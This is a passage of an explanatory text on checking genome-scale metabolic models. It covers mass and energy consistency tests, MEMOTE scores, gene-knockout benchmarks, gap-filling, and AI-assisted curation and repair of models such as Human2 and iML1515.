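If every substance has a fixed formula and every reaction balances, the network must be stoichiometrically consistent, because the molecular weights are positive masses that every reaction conserves. A model can therefore pass a balance check and fail the consistency test only if the balance check skipped something. Often it skipped the lipids, because their fatty tails vary in length and modellers tend to write the tail as R and leave its formula open.

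Suppose a model has a substance called "fatty acid" with no fixed formula. One reaction turns a 16-carbon acid into it, and another turns an 18-carbon acid into it. A third joins the 16-carbon acid to a two-carbon unit to make the 18-carbon acid. Counting atoms shows that the third reaction balances, but the check must skip the other two. If those two conserve mass, all the acids have the same mass, and the third reaction can conserve mass only if the two-carbon unit weighs nothing.

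In *Systematic diet composition swap in a mouse genome-scale metabolic model*, Clasen, Nunes and colleagues (2023) merged several human and mouse models and removed 83 reactions whose atoms did not balance. The merged model had no reactions with a carbon imbalance, but it scored poorly on stoichiometric consistency, entirely because of reactions involving lipids. The model was still useful. It predicted that a fatty, sugary diet would raise the liver's production of glycerol and succinate, and the team then measured higher levels of both in the livers of mice on that diet.

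Modellers can make lipids pass by using R in the same way in every reaction. Clasen and colleagues warn that this makes the arithmetic consistent but doesn't supply the lipids' real composition, which is hard to measure and varies between tissues. Haiman, Key and colleagues (2025) report in *RBC-GEM* that their red blood cell model, with 2,723 reactions, has 100% stoichiometric consistency. They also report that every reaction balances, but they exempt the few that pool individual lipids into a generic one.

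Another option is to discard the reactions that fail. *Cardinality optimization in constraint-based modelling* (Fleming, Haraldsdottir and colleagues, 2023) describes two versions of the human model Recon3D. The full version has 13,543 reactions, while the version for FBA, in which every internal reaction must be stoichiometrically consistent and able to carry a flux, has 10,600. Some of the 2,943 missing reactions may well take place in human cells.

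### Energy from nothing

A network can conserve mass perfectly and still produce free energy. Consider two reactions:

A + ADP + phosphate → B + ATP
B → A

Suppose A and B each have a mass of 10, ADP 4, phosphate 1 and ATP 5. The first reaction, A + ADP + phosphate → B + ATP, has a total mass of 15 on each side, and the second, B → A, has 10, so both balance. Run one after the other, they regenerate A and turn ADP and phosphate into ATP, so the modeled cell makes ATP without consuming any nutrients.

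To find such cycles, a program adds a reaction that uses up ATP, closes all uptake and calculates the largest flux the added reaction can have:

maximise v_use, subject to S v = 0, all uptake = 0 and the usual bounds.

The answer should be zero, but here all three reactions can run at a flux of 1 without any substance piling up or running out. They can run equally well at 1,000, so the computer returns whatever upper bound the modeller set.

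The contradiction resembles the one about mass. The first reaction can run unaided only if its ingredients hold at least as much energy as its products. ATP holds more than ADP and phosphate, so A must hold more than B. But B → A can run unaided only if B holds at least as much as A. Either the modeller has one of the directions wrong, or the two reactions run under different conditions in the real cell. The calculation identifies the cycle but doesn't show which reaction to change.

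Fritzemeier, Hartleb and colleagues (2017), in *Erroneous energy-generating cycles in published genome scale metabolic networks*, ran this test for ATP and 14 other energy carriers on every model in three databases. They found that 68% of the models could charge at least one carrier from nothing. These included 3 of the 79 models in BiGG, most of which people had curated carefully, and 185 of the 195 in ModelSEED, where software builds draft models from genomes. One cycle appeared in 99 of those drafts. It arose from two versions of the same enzyme's reaction running in opposite directions, one of which also charged a second energy carrier.

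Some violations are obvious. In an early version of the model in *Reconstruction of a Genome-Scale Metabolic Network for Shewanella oneidensis MR-1*, the bacterium's ATP production ran up to the numerical limit of 1,000. It fell to 31.3 after the builders corrected the direction of 92 reactions. Many other violations are hard to notice, because a growth rate that is a quarter or a third too high looks ordinary. When Fritzemeier and colleagues removed from 223 models the cycles that made energy from nothing, the maximum growth rate fell in 206 of them, typically by more than 25%.

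Repairing these errors takes more knowledge of biology than detecting them. Fritzemeier and colleagues used an algorithm that searches for the smallest set of reactions to switch off so that the cycles disappear and the cell can still grow. It usually took less than ten seconds, but in many cases it proposed removing ATP synthase, the enzyme with which cells make ATP by respiration. Removing it stops most of the free ATP but also most of the ATP that cells legitimately make, so the researchers had to rerun the search with an instruction to keep the enzyme. In another case, the model had the wrong number of protons accompanying malate or sodium across the cell membrane. The algorithm could not change that number, so it blocked the export of malate instead.

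People take similar shortcuts. In iJO1366, a carefully curated *E. coli* model, the builders had fixed the rates of six reactions at zero to keep the model from making energy from nothing. When Fritzemeier and colleagues switched these reactions back on in iJO1366 and 54 models derived from it, one energy-generating cycle returned in 45 of the 55 models and another in 46.

Modellers also close every inlet and try to produce each metabolite in turn, to check that the model doesn't create matter from nothing. *Personalized whole‐body models integrate metabolism, physiology, and the gut microbiome* applies such a "leak test" to models of the entire human body, organ by organ.

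### Blocked reactions

A blocked reaction, like the one just before the gap in GPT's *E. coli* networks, has zero flux in every steady state. To find blocked reactions in a large network, a program allows all uptake and calculates the largest and smallest flux that each reaction can have. If both are zero, the reaction is blocked.

This check would probably have exposed that gap by listing the reactions on either side of it. But a blocked reaction can also accurately reflect incomplete knowledge. Haiman and colleagues deliberately left some in their model because it is often unclear whether an enzyme in a red blood cell is left over from the cell's development or has some other function there.

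A modeller can remove the warning by deleting the blocked reaction or by adding another that uses up its product, which is a form of gap-filling. Neither change requires evidence about what the cell contains.

### The MEMOTE suite and its score

Lieven, Beber and colleagues (2020), in *MEMOTE for standardized genome-scale metabolic model testing*, combined these checks in one free program. Its tests cover stoichiometry, the growth reaction, the presence of basic components such as genes and formulas, and annotation, meaning labels that link each component to public databases. A reviewer can run it once on a finished model. A team still building a model can have it run after every edit and use the record to find which edit caused a problem.

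The team tested MEMOTE on 10,780 models from seven collections. Among published hand-built models outside the curated BiGG collection, about 70% had at least one metabolite that violated mass balance. Models from modern automated pipelines did better and were stoichiometrically consistent, probably because the pipelines take their reactions from databases where the reactions are already balanced. This consistency is weak evidence that the models handle energy correctly, since many ModelSEED drafts could make energy from nothing three years earlier.

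About 20% of reactions were blocked in the BiGG models, and about 30% in two of the automated collections. Lieven and colleagues regard blocked reactions as a sign of low quality only when they exceed about half of a model's reactions. Path2Models, an older automated collection, had very few blocked reactions but serious violations of mass conservation, so a low share of blocked reactions does not guarantee that models conserve mass.

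MEMOTE condenses many of its results into a single percentage. According to MEMOTE's *Understanding the reports*, each scored test gives a result between 0 and 100%, and the total is a weighted average:

score = (w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + …) / (w₁ + w₂ + …)

where s is a result and w is its weight. Lieven and colleagues gave stoichiometric consistency more weight than most labels, because an inconsistent model can send researchers down blind alleys.

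A hypothetical shorter suite could give consistency a weight of 3, and mass balance, charge balance and the labels for metabolites, reactions and genes a weight of 1 each. A model that fully passes the consistency and balance checks but has no labels scores 5/8, or 62.5%. A model that fails the consistency check, balances 90% of its reactions for mass and for charge, and has every label scores 4.8/8, or 60%. The scores are nearly equal, although the first model only needs labels and the second may create matter from nothing.

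Real scores are similarly hard to interpret. The red blood cell model of Haiman and colleagues is fully consistent and balances the charge in 99.8% of its reactions, but it scores only about 83%. Most of the missing points must come from other tests, probably those for labels, which the newest parts of the model largely lack. *Evaluation of Genome-Scale Model Reconstruction Strategies for Lentilactobacillus kefiri DH5* describes a bacterial model whose curators removed duplicate metabolites and cut the number of unbalanced reactions from 48 to 4. A sub-total of the model's score rose from 95% to 98%. Hardly anyone would worry about a model at 95%, although any one of those reactions could have spoiled a prediction.

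A model of the wrong organism can also score highly. The scored tests apply to any species, which makes scores comparable, but it also means that an excellent *E. coli* model could be renamed as a model of the tuberculosis bacterium and keep its score. A model that cannot grow on any food could still score well too. MEMOTE tests for growth but leaves the result out of the score, because not every metabolic model is meant to simulate growth.

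### Checks on AI-assisted edits in Human2

Human2, the genome-scale model of human metabolism, has 12,931 reactions and 2,848 genes. Its predecessor, Human1, contained 26,246 gene-reaction pairs. Some were wrong, but reviewing them all by hand was impractical. *Reconstruction of human metabolic models with large language models* reports that the builders gave GPT-4 a description of each gene's function and asked whether it matched the reaction. GPT-4 classed 7,774 pairs as consistent and 2,195 as inconsistent. For the other 16,277 (62%), the descriptions were too vague or incomplete for GPT-4 to decide.

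Curators then reviewed the 2,195 flagged pairs and found that 210 of the flags, just under 10%, were mistaken. They used the rest to update 1,135 gene rules and remove 203 genes. Because this review covered only the flagged pairs, a wrong pair that GPT-4 had accepted could have stayed in the model.

Every proposed edit, whether from a person or a language model, must also pass automatic checks before it enters the shared version. One check converts the file to another format and back to confirm that its structure survives. Another tests whether the model can still perform 57 metabolic tasks that human cells need. Others look for duplicate reactions, dead ends, and unused genes or metabolites. If any check fails, the software blocks the edit until someone fixes the problem. Human2 has a MEMOTE score of 81%.

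These checks protect the model against edits that break it, but they would have had little chance of catching the 210 mistaken flags. Suppose an enzyme consists of two proteins, so that its reaction needs gene X AND gene Y, and an editor changes the AND to OR. The reaction's atoms still balance, and the model still performs its 57 tasks, because the software tests those tasks with all the genes present. But the model now predicts that a cell can lose gene X without harm. Human1 contained wrong ORs of this kind, and correcting them helped Human2 predict which genes are essential. The evidence for that improvement came from experiments on human cell lines, which the builders compare with each major release.

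### Comparison with computer-checked proofs

Mathematicians face a similar problem when an AI system writes a proof that is too long to read. They can require the proof in a formal language such as Lean, so that a small program can check that every step follows from the axioms and earlier steps. If the proof passes, the theorem as stated is proved, no matter who wrote the proof or whether anyone understands it. People still have to read the theorem statement to make sure it expresses what they meant.

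A conservation check can also prove that a network is stoichiometrically consistent. The masses given above for A, B, ADP, phosphate and ATP prove this for the two-reaction network, and anyone can confirm it by adding them up. The proof is a little less secure for large models, because the software works with rounded numbers. Fleming and colleagues note that the software may wrongly report no solution for a model that covers processes of very different scales.

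The larger difference is that a proof in mathematics establishes the theorem people wanted to know about, while a proof about a cell model establishes only that a set of positive masses exists, or that the listed reactions cannot make ATP from nothing. A biologist wants to know whether the cell contains those reactions, and no calculation on the model file alone can determine that.

A huge number of wrong models pass both tests. If a network passes, it still passes after any of its reactions are deleted, because a deletion removes a constraint on the masses and cannot open a new route to free energy. In a network with 95 reactions, the size of the *E. coli* core model, keeping or deleting each reaction gives 2⁹⁵ versions (about 4 × 10²⁸), including an empty one, and at most one of them contains exactly the reactions that the cell has.

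These checks therefore rule out only impossible models, and the possible ones can differ greatly. Once the *Shewanella* model could no longer make energy from nothing, it made ATP at a rate of 31.3. Its builders then noticed that its respiration yielded 1.5 ATP per oxygen atom, compared with 2.5 in an earlier model based on the literature. When they adopted the earlier model's respiratory reactions, the rate rose to 54.5. Neither rate requires energy from nothing, so the builders needed published knowledge of the bacterium to choose between them.

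## Tests against mutants in well-studied organisms

A model that conserves mass and energy may still contain reactions that the organism lacks, or omit reactions that it has. Modellers look for these errors by deleting a gene from a genome-scale metabolic model (GEM), using flux balance analysis (FBA) to predict whether the cell can still grow, and checking the prediction against a real knockout of the same gene. A program can do this for every gene that has been knocked out, across dozens of nutrient sources.

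The program first uses the model's AND and OR rules to find which reactions the cell loses when it loses the gene. A reaction with an OR rule survives the loss of one gene because another gene encodes an isoenzyme, a different enzyme that catalyses the same reaction. The program then calculates the growth rate without the lost reactions. Modellers usually count a rate below 0.001 per hour as no growth.

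Laboratories measure the real mutants in two main ways. In one, researchers grow mutants as separate colonies on a plate, using strains from the Keio collection, a library of almost 4,000 *E. coli* strains that each lack one gene. In the other, they give each mutant a DNA barcode, grow thousands of mutants together in one flask and count the barcodes. They use the counts to calculate a fitness value on a logarithmic scale, where 0 means normal growth and −2 means about a quarter of it. Researchers can learn little from either method about the 300 or so genes that *E. coli* needs even in a rich broth, because mutants without them don't survive long enough to test.

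### Precision and recall

Suppose an organism has 1,000 genes, of which 50 are essential. A model that predicts normal growth whichever gene is deleted is right about the other 950, so it scores 95% without identifying any essential genes.

Precision and recall reveal this failure. Precision is the share of the genes predicted to be essential that really are. Recall, which Tewari and colleagues calculated for reactions, is here the share of essential genes that the model correctly identifies. The model that always predicts growth has a recall of zero, and its precision is undefined because it never predicts that a gene is essential. A better model might predict that 60 genes are essential and be right about 40 of them. Its precision would be 40/60, or 67%, and its recall would be 40/50, or 80%. But its overall agreement would be 97%, only two percentage points higher than the first model's.

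Real data are about as lopsided. In *Gene Dispensability in Escherichia coli Grown in Thirty Different Carbon Environments*, Tong, French and colleagues (2020) grew 3,796 mutants on plates that each contained one of 30 carbon sources, such as glucose, xylose or acetate. For the 1,402 genes in both datasets, they compared the results with EcoCyc, a metabolic model built from a database of *E. coli* research.

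| | Model predicts growth | Model predicts no growth |
|---|---|---|
| Mutant grew | 38,362 | 1,167 |
| Mutant did not grow | 645 | 1,886 |

The model was right in 95.7% of cases, but predicting growth every time would have been right in 94.0%. This small gap understates how well the model found the mutants that could not grow. It identified 75% of them (recall), and 62% of its predictions of no growth were correct (precision).

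### Errors in the experiment

The model was wrong about 33 genes on all 30 carbon sources, and Tong and colleagues investigated why. Seven of the strains had duplicated the gene they were supposed to lack, so they grew even though the gene is essential.

The researchers regrew the other 26 mutants in liquid. Nine that had grown on plates did not grow in liquid, and all nine lacked genes for making vitamins. On a plate, 1,536 colonies sit close together, and a mutant that cannot make a vitamin may survive on traces that leak from its neighbours. One such mutant needs less than half a billionth of a gram of the vitamin biotin per millilitre.

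That left 17 genes. Mutants lacking 11 of them grew in some published experiments but not in others, so the right answer is unclear. Mutants lacking the other six grew in every data set, so the model was clearly wrong about them. One of the six genes, *zupT*, encodes a protein that brings metal ions into the cell. The model had no other way to take in these ions, but the living bacterium evidently has one.

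The model's predictions for many genes were also wrong on only some carbon sources, often because FBA ignores regulation. For example, it predicted that a mutant without its sorbitol transporter could take in sorbitol through the transporter for galactitol, a similar substance. The real mutant could not grow on sorbitol, probably because *E. coli* makes too little of the galactitol transporter under those conditions.

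### Four *E. coli* models that seemed to get worse

Leaked vitamins can make a better model look worse than the one it replaced. *Evaluating E. coli genome-scale metabolic model accuracy with high-throughput mutant fitness data* (Bernstein, Akkas and colleagues, 2023) tested four successive GEMs of *E. coli*, published between 2003 and 2017, against barcoded mutants for thousands of genes on 25 carbon sources. Each model covered more of these genes than the last.

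A model predicts either growth or no growth, but fitness varies by degree, so the comparison needs a threshold below which fitness counts as no growth. The researchers tried every threshold, plotted precision against recall and measured the area under the curve, which is 1 for a perfect model. They preferred this area to overall agreement because a modeller can raise agreement by adding genes that do nothing. If the better model in the 1,000-gene example gained 1,000 such genes, its agreement would rise from 97% to 98.5%, while its precision and recall would stay at 67% and 80%.

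The ranking of the models depended on the measure used. The newest model had higher overall agreement than the one before it (93.8% against 92.8%), but the area under the curve fell with each new version.

Bernstein and colleagues then examined the errors of the newest model, iML1515. It wrongly predicted no growth for mutants in 21 genes that help make biotin, thiamin, pantothenate, tetrahydrofolate or NAD⁺. The recipe for the growth medium contains none of these substances, so the researchers had left them out of the simulated medium too. When they added these substances to the simulation, the errors largely disappeared.

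The mutants could have carried over a stock of the substances from the richer medium they grew in before the experiment, or taken them from other mutants in the flask. An experiment that sampled the mutants after 5 and 12 generations helps to distinguish these explanations. Mutants in the genes for pantothenate, thiamin and NAD⁺ were slightly behind after 5 generations and far behind after 12, as expected if they were using up a stock. Mutants in the genes for biotin and tetrahydrofolate were only slightly behind even after 12 generations, when repeated division would have diluted any stock about 4,000-fold. They were probably using what other cells released, which also fits the difference Tong and colleagues saw between plates and liquid.

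When the researchers added the vitamins to the simulated medium, all four models scored higher and the downward trend reversed. The newer models had looked worse partly because they were more realistic. They include more of these substances in the growth reaction, so they correctly predict that a cell needs a supply of them. An older model without that requirement was scored as correct when a mutant grew on leftover supplies. Much of the apparent decline therefore came from an error in how the researchers had represented the experiment, which improving the models would not have fixed.

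Other errors did seem to come from iML1515 itself. Mutants without *serA*, *serB* or *serC*, three genes for making the amino acid serine, grew poorly in the flask but well in the model. The simulated mutants made serine from glycine by running one reaction backwards. Once the researchers made that reaction one-way, the model correctly predicted poor growth for all three mutants.

In the model, isoenzymes could also replace the products of eight essential genes, but they don't seem to do so in living cells. For example, the *dmlA* product could replace the *leuB* product in the model, but *E. coli* makes more than 50 times as much of the *dmlA* product when D-malate is present as when it is growing on glucose. Without D-malate, there is probably too little to rescue the *leuB* mutant. The score rose when the researchers removed these isoenzymes from the model.

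The repairs for serine and the isoenzymes have weaker support than the one for vitamins. Separate experiments back the vitamin explanation, but the researchers made the other repairs to fit the same data they used to score the model. For *aroK*, they raised the score by removing an isoenzyme that earlier biochemists had found to be about 100 times as active as the product of *aroK*. Bernstein and colleagues acknowledge that other changes could have corrected the same predictions. With all the repairs, the area under the curve was about 0.84.

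*GEMsembler* later uses the same mutant data to compare automatically built *E. coli* models with iML1515 and its repaired version. The repaired version has an unfair advantage, because its builders had already seen the data.

Nobody has to understand a model to run a knockout test on it. The program returns a score and a list of genes, however long or strange the model is. Bernstein and colleagues trained a second program to identify wrong growth predictions from the simulated fluxes. Its performance was weak but better than chance, and it pointed to the flow of hydrogen ions in and out of the cell as a likely source of error. But neither program could have shown that mutants were sharing vitamins in the flask, because finding that required someone who knew how the experiment worked.

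### A cell in which most genes are essential

In a minimal cell, the easy guess is that deleting a gene will kill the cell. Breuer, Earnest and colleagues built a metabolic model of JCVI-syn3A, the bacterium that Thornburg and colleagues later simulated in three dimensions, in *Essential metabolism for a minimal cell* (2019). The model has 338 reactions and covers 155 of the cell's 493 genes.

To find out which genes are essential, the researchers inserted pieces of DNA called transposons at random places in the genomes of many cells. An insertion usually disables the gene it lands in. Few insertions are found in essential genes, because cells with them die. If losing a gene only slows growth, insertions in it are present at first but become rare after several rounds of growth, as faster-growing cells outnumber the others. Breuer and colleagues call these genes quasi-essential.

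Experiments showed that 92% of the genes in the model were essential or quasi-essential in the living cell. The model classed 79% as essential, and all of those were at least quasi-essential in the experiments. The model and the experiments therefore agreed on about 87% of the genes, which is lower than the 92% agreement from calling every gene essential.

The Matthews correlation coefficient gives no credit for such a guess. Let a be the number of correct predictions of no growth, b the number of correct predictions of growth, c the number of wrong predictions of no growth and d the number of wrong predictions of growth. Then

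MCC = (ab − cd) / √((a + c)(a + d)(b + c)(b + d)).

A perfect model scores 1 and random guessing scores about 0. A model that gives the same answer for every gene makes the formula 0/0, which statisticians conventionally count as 0. The minimal-cell model scored 0.59. Applying the formula to the table from Tong and colleagues gives 0.66 for *E. coli*. The two models therefore do about equally well by this measure, although their raw agreement differs by nearly nine points.

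This experiment has its own errors. The cell cannot live without the gene *secA*, yet the gene had many insertions in its last quarter, presumably because the protein still works with a damaged end. The test also covers only genes that are in the model. Breuer and colleagues counted 30 essential genes whose function is unclear, and leaving them out does not lower a metabolic model's score.

### Gap-filling

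When a real mutant grows and the simulated one does not, the model may lack a reaction. Gap-filling software searches a database of known reactions for a small set that would let the model grow, and adds those reactions. Modellers also use the software on new draft models, which often cannot grow at all. For example, *How accurate is automated gap filling of metabolic models?* (Karp, Weaver and Latendresse, 2018) starts from a draft for the gut bacterium *Bifidobacterium longum* that could make only 15 of the 53 substances it needed.

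Gap-filling can add a false mechanism to a model if the simulated test is wrong. Suppose a mutant cannot make biotin but grows on biotin from its neighbours, and the modeller has left biotin out of the simulated medium. The gap-filling software then adds a reaction from another species so that the simulated mutant can make biotin. The model now matches the experiment and may pass every conservation check, but it contains a pathway that the bacterium does not have. It will predict that the mutant grows in a clean culture without biotin, where the real mutant would die. Bernstein and colleagues therefore advise modellers who gap-fill on mutant data to allow for vitamins that the mutants share or carry over.

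A wrongly added reaction is hard to notice afterwards because it improves the model's score. Checking each proposed reaction against many other mutants and foods helps catch it. *Gap-filling analysis of the iJO1366 Escherichia coli metabolic network reconstruction* (Orth and Palsson, 2012) compared an *E. coli* model with 13,470 growth results and used gap-filling to generate 1,176 possible repairs. On average, a repair corrected 7.48 wrong predictions of no growth but created 7.07 wrong predictions of growth. Only 144 of the repairs corrected errors without creating new ones.

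Even a repair with a good score may be the wrong kind. Many of the proposals let the cell import a cofactor containing molybdenum, because mutants that could not make the cofactor grew anyway. Orth and Palsson thought it more likely that *E. coli* can grow without it. If so, the right repair would be to remove the cofactor from the growth reaction, but the software only adds reactions.

They also tested one proposal in the laboratory. The original model could not grow on myo-inositol, a sugar-like substance, as its only carbon source, but it could once they added a reaction that breaks myo-inositol down. The real bacterium also grew on it, though very slowly. Orth and Palsson then tested knockouts of four genes that might encode the enzyme for this reaction, and the one without *yhiJ* did not grow on myo-inositol at all, although it grew normally on glucose. This is much better evidence than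 a higher score, because the experiment was new and its result could have contradicted the proposal.

Karp and colleagues compared gap-filling software with an experienced modeller to measure how often the software picks the right reactions. For *B. longum*, the modeller added 13 reactions and the program added 12, and eight reactions were in both sets. If the modeller was right every time, the program had a precision of 67% and a recall of 62%. The comparison covered only one organism and one program, but some causes of the errors are general. For example, any of four reactions in the database would have let the model make the amino acid asparagine, and the program chose among them at random. The modeller chose a different one because the bacterium has other enzymes from the same pathway.

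A knockout test helps little in choosing among such reactions. The software adds a reaction because the model cannot grow without it, so the reaction will be essential in the model whether or not it exists in the cell. Latendresse and Karp (2018), in *Evaluation of reaction gap-filling accuracy by randomization*, avoided this problem by deleting reactions at random from a working *E. coli* model and checking whether the software put them back. The 13 versions of the software they tried differed widely in accuracy.

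*A Combinatorial Optimisation Approach to Multi-factorial Gap-filling in Genome-scale Metabolic Models (GEMs)* (2026) reports that if a modeller fills gaps for one growth medium at a time, the final model can depend on the order of the media, and it may grow where the organism does not. The paper proposes fitting the model to all the media together.

Draft models of less familiar species can contain many reactions that gap-filling added without a gene to support them. *Metabolic Modeling of Streptococcus mutans Reveals Complex Nutrient Requirements* describes an automatic draft for a bacterium that lives in the mouth, in which 237 of the 701 reactions were added this way. The draft also lacked many features typical of lactic acid bacteria, so the researchers abandoned it and built the model by hand.

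### AI systems that repair models

Gong, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Action Entropy*, trained a neural network to repair models by adding and deleting reactions. They built draft models automatically for thousands of microbes and compared them with laboratory records of which nutrients each microbe can use. Of these, 3,978 drafts agreed with the records and 28,842 did not. During training, the network proposed changes to a draft and was rewarded for how well the changed model matched the records.

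The researchers then tested the network on 2,212 drafts for species it had not seen, giving it the draft and the microbe's proteins but not the growth records. With one attempt per draft, it matched all the records for about 8% of the drafts. With 32 attempts, at least one succeeded for 20.1%. The second figure is less useful for a microbe that nobody has studied, because without growth records a biologist could not tell which of the 32 models was the good one.

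A repair can also match the growth records and still be wrong. For one bacterium, Gong and colleagues found that the network could correct a prediction about nitrate either by stopping nitrate from entering the cell or by deleting two reactions that process it inside. These are different claims about the bacterium, but the growth records fit both.

### From *E. coli* to a species few people have studied

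*E. coli* is a benchmark organism, a species studied so thoroughly that modellers have abundant data to test their work against. Most species have no mutant library. *An experimentally validated manually curated genome-scale metabolic model of Enterococcus faecium TX0016* therefore compares its model's predictions with mutants of a related species, *E. faecalis*, for 349 genes that the two species share. This is better than no test, but a disagreement could mean either that the model is wrong or that the two species differ.

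Such differences exist even within one species. A study cited in *Towards the construction of a virtual yeast* (Qian, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) found that 18.5% of knockout effects in baker's yeast depend on the strain's other genes. A model that is right about the standard laboratory strain could therefore be wrong about a brewing strain. *E. coli* modellers have begun to account for this. *Rare metabolic gene essentiality is a determinant of microniche adaptation* tests models of 12 strains against knockouts from each strain.

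Good results in a benchmark organism also depend on how much work people have put into its model. *Accurate prediction of gene deletion phenotypes with Flux Cone Learning* presents a program that learns from known knockouts, using the fluxes that a GEM allows. The program predicted essential genes better than FBA in yeast, but only slightly better in hamster cells, probably because the hamster model is less complete. Success in *E. coli* shows that a method can work with a well-curated network and plenty of data, which little-studied species lack.

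Another problem is that a language model has probably been trained on the answers. Lists of essential *E. coli* genes, results from the Keio collection and several generations of hand-built models have been public for years. An AI system that reproduces a published model, including corrections made after earlier knockout tests, will do well on the next such test even if it cannot work out the metabolism of a bacterium that no one has described. Tewari and colleagues had the same worry about the high recall of their *E. coli* networks.

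Knowledge of the literature helps a language model build a good model of *E. coli*. *On the Codesign of Scientific Experiments and Industrial Systems* (2026) recommends language models for gap-filling because they can suggest reactions that appear in papers but not in the standard databases. But because this advantage depends on published work, a high score in *E. coli* probably overstates how well language models would do with a species that has few papers.

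Developers of specialised neural networks can choose the training data. In *MetaGEM*, Xiao, Zheng and Li (2026) trained a network to predict which substances an enzyme acts on. If a test enzyme closely resembled one from training, the network could reproduce a memorised answer, so they grouped the enzymes by similarity and kept whole groups out of training. A biologist who uses a commercial language model cannot remove the *E. coli* literature from its training data, but can test the model on mutants measured after its training ended, preferably in a species with little published work.

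### What a fuller benchmark would need

Most knockout tests measure only whether a cell missing one gene can grow on a given food. A model can predict this correctly and still be wrong about nearly everything else in the cell. In yeast, GEMs already match measured growth well, with an average R² of about 0.84 (1 is a perfect fit). But Qian and colleagues point out that these models do not predict the concentrations of substances inside the cell.

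The proposed "virtual yeast" is an AI agent that would coordinate eight modules for functions such as metabolism, protein production and the response to stress. It is a plan for the next five to ten years and has not been built. The proposal uses yeast because it is a single cell with the same basic compartments as a human cell, and because biologists have already measured so many of its mutants. These include 23 million double mutants, in which researchers found about a million gene interactions. A double mutant can lack both members of a pair of isoenzymes, so it directly tests an OR rule, which says that either enzyme is enough for the reaction. A single knockout cannot test this because the other enzyme is still present.

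The existing data have large gaps. Researchers collected them under standard laboratory conditions, seldom at enough time points to follow a change, and mostly as averages over many cells. To start filling these gaps, Qian and colleagues exposed 12 varied strains to more than 200 combinations of foods, temperatures and chemicals. They have over 15,000 measurements of the cells' proteins, taken at six time points, as well as over 5,000 measurements of metabolites and over 2,500 growth curves. A model that predicted all of these would be far less likely to be right for the wrong reason than one that predicted only growth.

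However, the same data are meant for training. In the plan, an AI system chooses the experiments where its predictions are least certain, robots do much of the work, and the results train the next version. This is an efficient way to improve a model, but a result used in training can no longer serve as a test. Qian and colleagues intend to evaluate the virtual yeast on benchmarks that experts define, which will need strains and conditions excluded from training.

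## Checking modules one at a time and then the assembled cell

When a simulated mutant grows and the real one dies, biologists know the model has a fault but not where it is. In a metabolic model, they can search the reactions around the missing gene. In a whole-cell model, the fault could also lie in how the cell copies its DNA, makes its proteins or breaks them down. Model builders therefore divide the cell into submodels, or modules, and test each one alone before joining them. A module is short enough for a specialist to read, and laboratories have often studied the same process in isolation.

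Karr and colleagues built, fitted and tested each of the 28 submodels of *Mycoplasma genitalium* separately. They then linked the submodels through the shared state variables, wrote the rules for dividing supplies, and adjusted the parameters until the submodels were consistent with one another.

Running the submodels separately within each simulated second is safe only if the processes hardly affect one another in that time. A modeller can check this by halving the time step and seeing whether the results change. The parameter adjustments are more troublesome, because a submodel that passed its test with one value may fail with another. The modeller therefore has to repeat the tests after joining the submodels.

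### Problems that appear at the joins

Suppose a modeller tests the DNA replication submodel with plenty of building blocks. It copies the chromosome at full speed and passes. In the assembled *M. genitalium* model, replication starts at full speed, uses up the stock of building blocks, and then slows to the rate at which metabolism makes new ones. Neither the replication submodel nor the metabolism submodel contains an error, but testing them separately would not have revealed the slowdown.

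Joining submodels can also expose contradictions between measurements. The measured mass of DNA in an *M. genitalium* cell was less than a third of the mass of its chromosome calculated from the sequence. A modeller could use either figure in a separate module without noticing a problem. A living cell needs at least one whole chromosome, so the builders trusted the sequence.

The submodels also did not account for 44% of the energy that the cell produces during growth. Karr and colleagues point out that other researchers have seen bacteria produce more energy than they seem to need. The excess could therefore be real, or the model could lack some processes that use energy.

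### Results for *M. genitalium*

Besides the metabolite concentrations discussed earlier, the builders compared the assembled model's fluxes with data they had not used to fit it. The model correctly gave glycolysis more than 100 times the flux of two smaller pathways.

The whole-cell model correctly predicted whether a gene was essential for 316 of 401 genes, or 79%. Calling every gene essential would have been right 85% of the time, because experiments had classed 341 of them as essential. The model's Matthews correlation coefficient, a measure on which that guess would score zero, is 0.44, compared with 0.59 for the metabolic model of JCVI-syn3A. The whole-cell model had a harder task, since it also covers genes for processes such as protein production and cell division.

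Karr and colleagues also measured the growth of 12 mutants, and eight of the rates were consistent with the model. The failures were useful for finding errors in the model. For example, a mutant without the gene *thyA* grew too fast in the model. This mutant cannot make one of the building blocks of DNA in the usual way, but an enzyme called Tdk provides another route. The builders had taken Tdk's speed from a distantly related organism and used the highest value they found, to avoid restricting the cell unnecessarily. Only a narrow range of lower speeds gave the right growth for both the mutant and the normal cell, and that range agreed with a measurement from a closer relative. The laboratory confirmed predictions of this kind by experiment in 2013.

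*M. genitalium* is hard to test more thoroughly. It resists most antibiotics, and no one has a fully defined growth medium for it, which rules out many standard experiments. Only 27.5% of the model's parameter values came from measurements of *M. genitalium* itself, so a disagreement with experiment could mean that a value from another species doesn't apply.

### A doubling time of 125 minutes

Macklin and colleagues built a model of *E. coli* in which every parameter value came from published work on *E. coli*. When they simulated growth on glucose with these values, the median cell took 125 minutes to double, compared with 44 minutes for real cells. The published measurements therefore could not all be right, at least not in the way the model combined them.

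To find the cause, the researchers ran the 20,000 short simulations, each covering ten seconds of the cell's life. Each run changed a random tenth of the parameters, so each parameter changed in about 2,000 runs, going up in about half and down in the rest. For each parameter, the researchers subtracted the average growth rate when it was down from the average when it was up. The changes to other parameters were random, so they roughly cancelled out in the averages.

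The parameters with the largest effects mostly concerned RNA polymerases, which copy genes into RNA; ribosomes, which use the RNA to make proteins; and the enzymes that break RNA down. The list also included CdsA, an enzyme that helps make the cell membrane.

A parameter can have a large effect on growth and still be correct, so this list only showed which parameters might be wrong. The researchers next tried increasing the cell's production of RNA polymerase and ribosomes. Neither increase alone brought the doubling time down to 44 minutes, but the two together did.

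Several parameters control how much of this machinery a cell makes. To choose among them, Macklin and colleagues asked how well independent measurements agreed on each parameter, whether changing it could correct the doubling time, and whether the cell would then contain realistic numbers of RNA polymerases and ribosomes. They chose the transcription rates of the relevant genes. These rates varied considerably between experiments. They then calculated new rates from the measured doubling time. The RNA polymerase genes needed roughly twice their original rate. Some ribosome genes needed more than three times their original rate, while others needed a lower rate than before. To keep the total amount of RNA the same, they lowered the rates of all other genes to about 89% of their original values.

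The cell in the corrected model doubles in about 44 minutes, but this is no longer evidence that the model is right, because the researchers used that doubling time to set the rates. They did the same for two other growth conditions.

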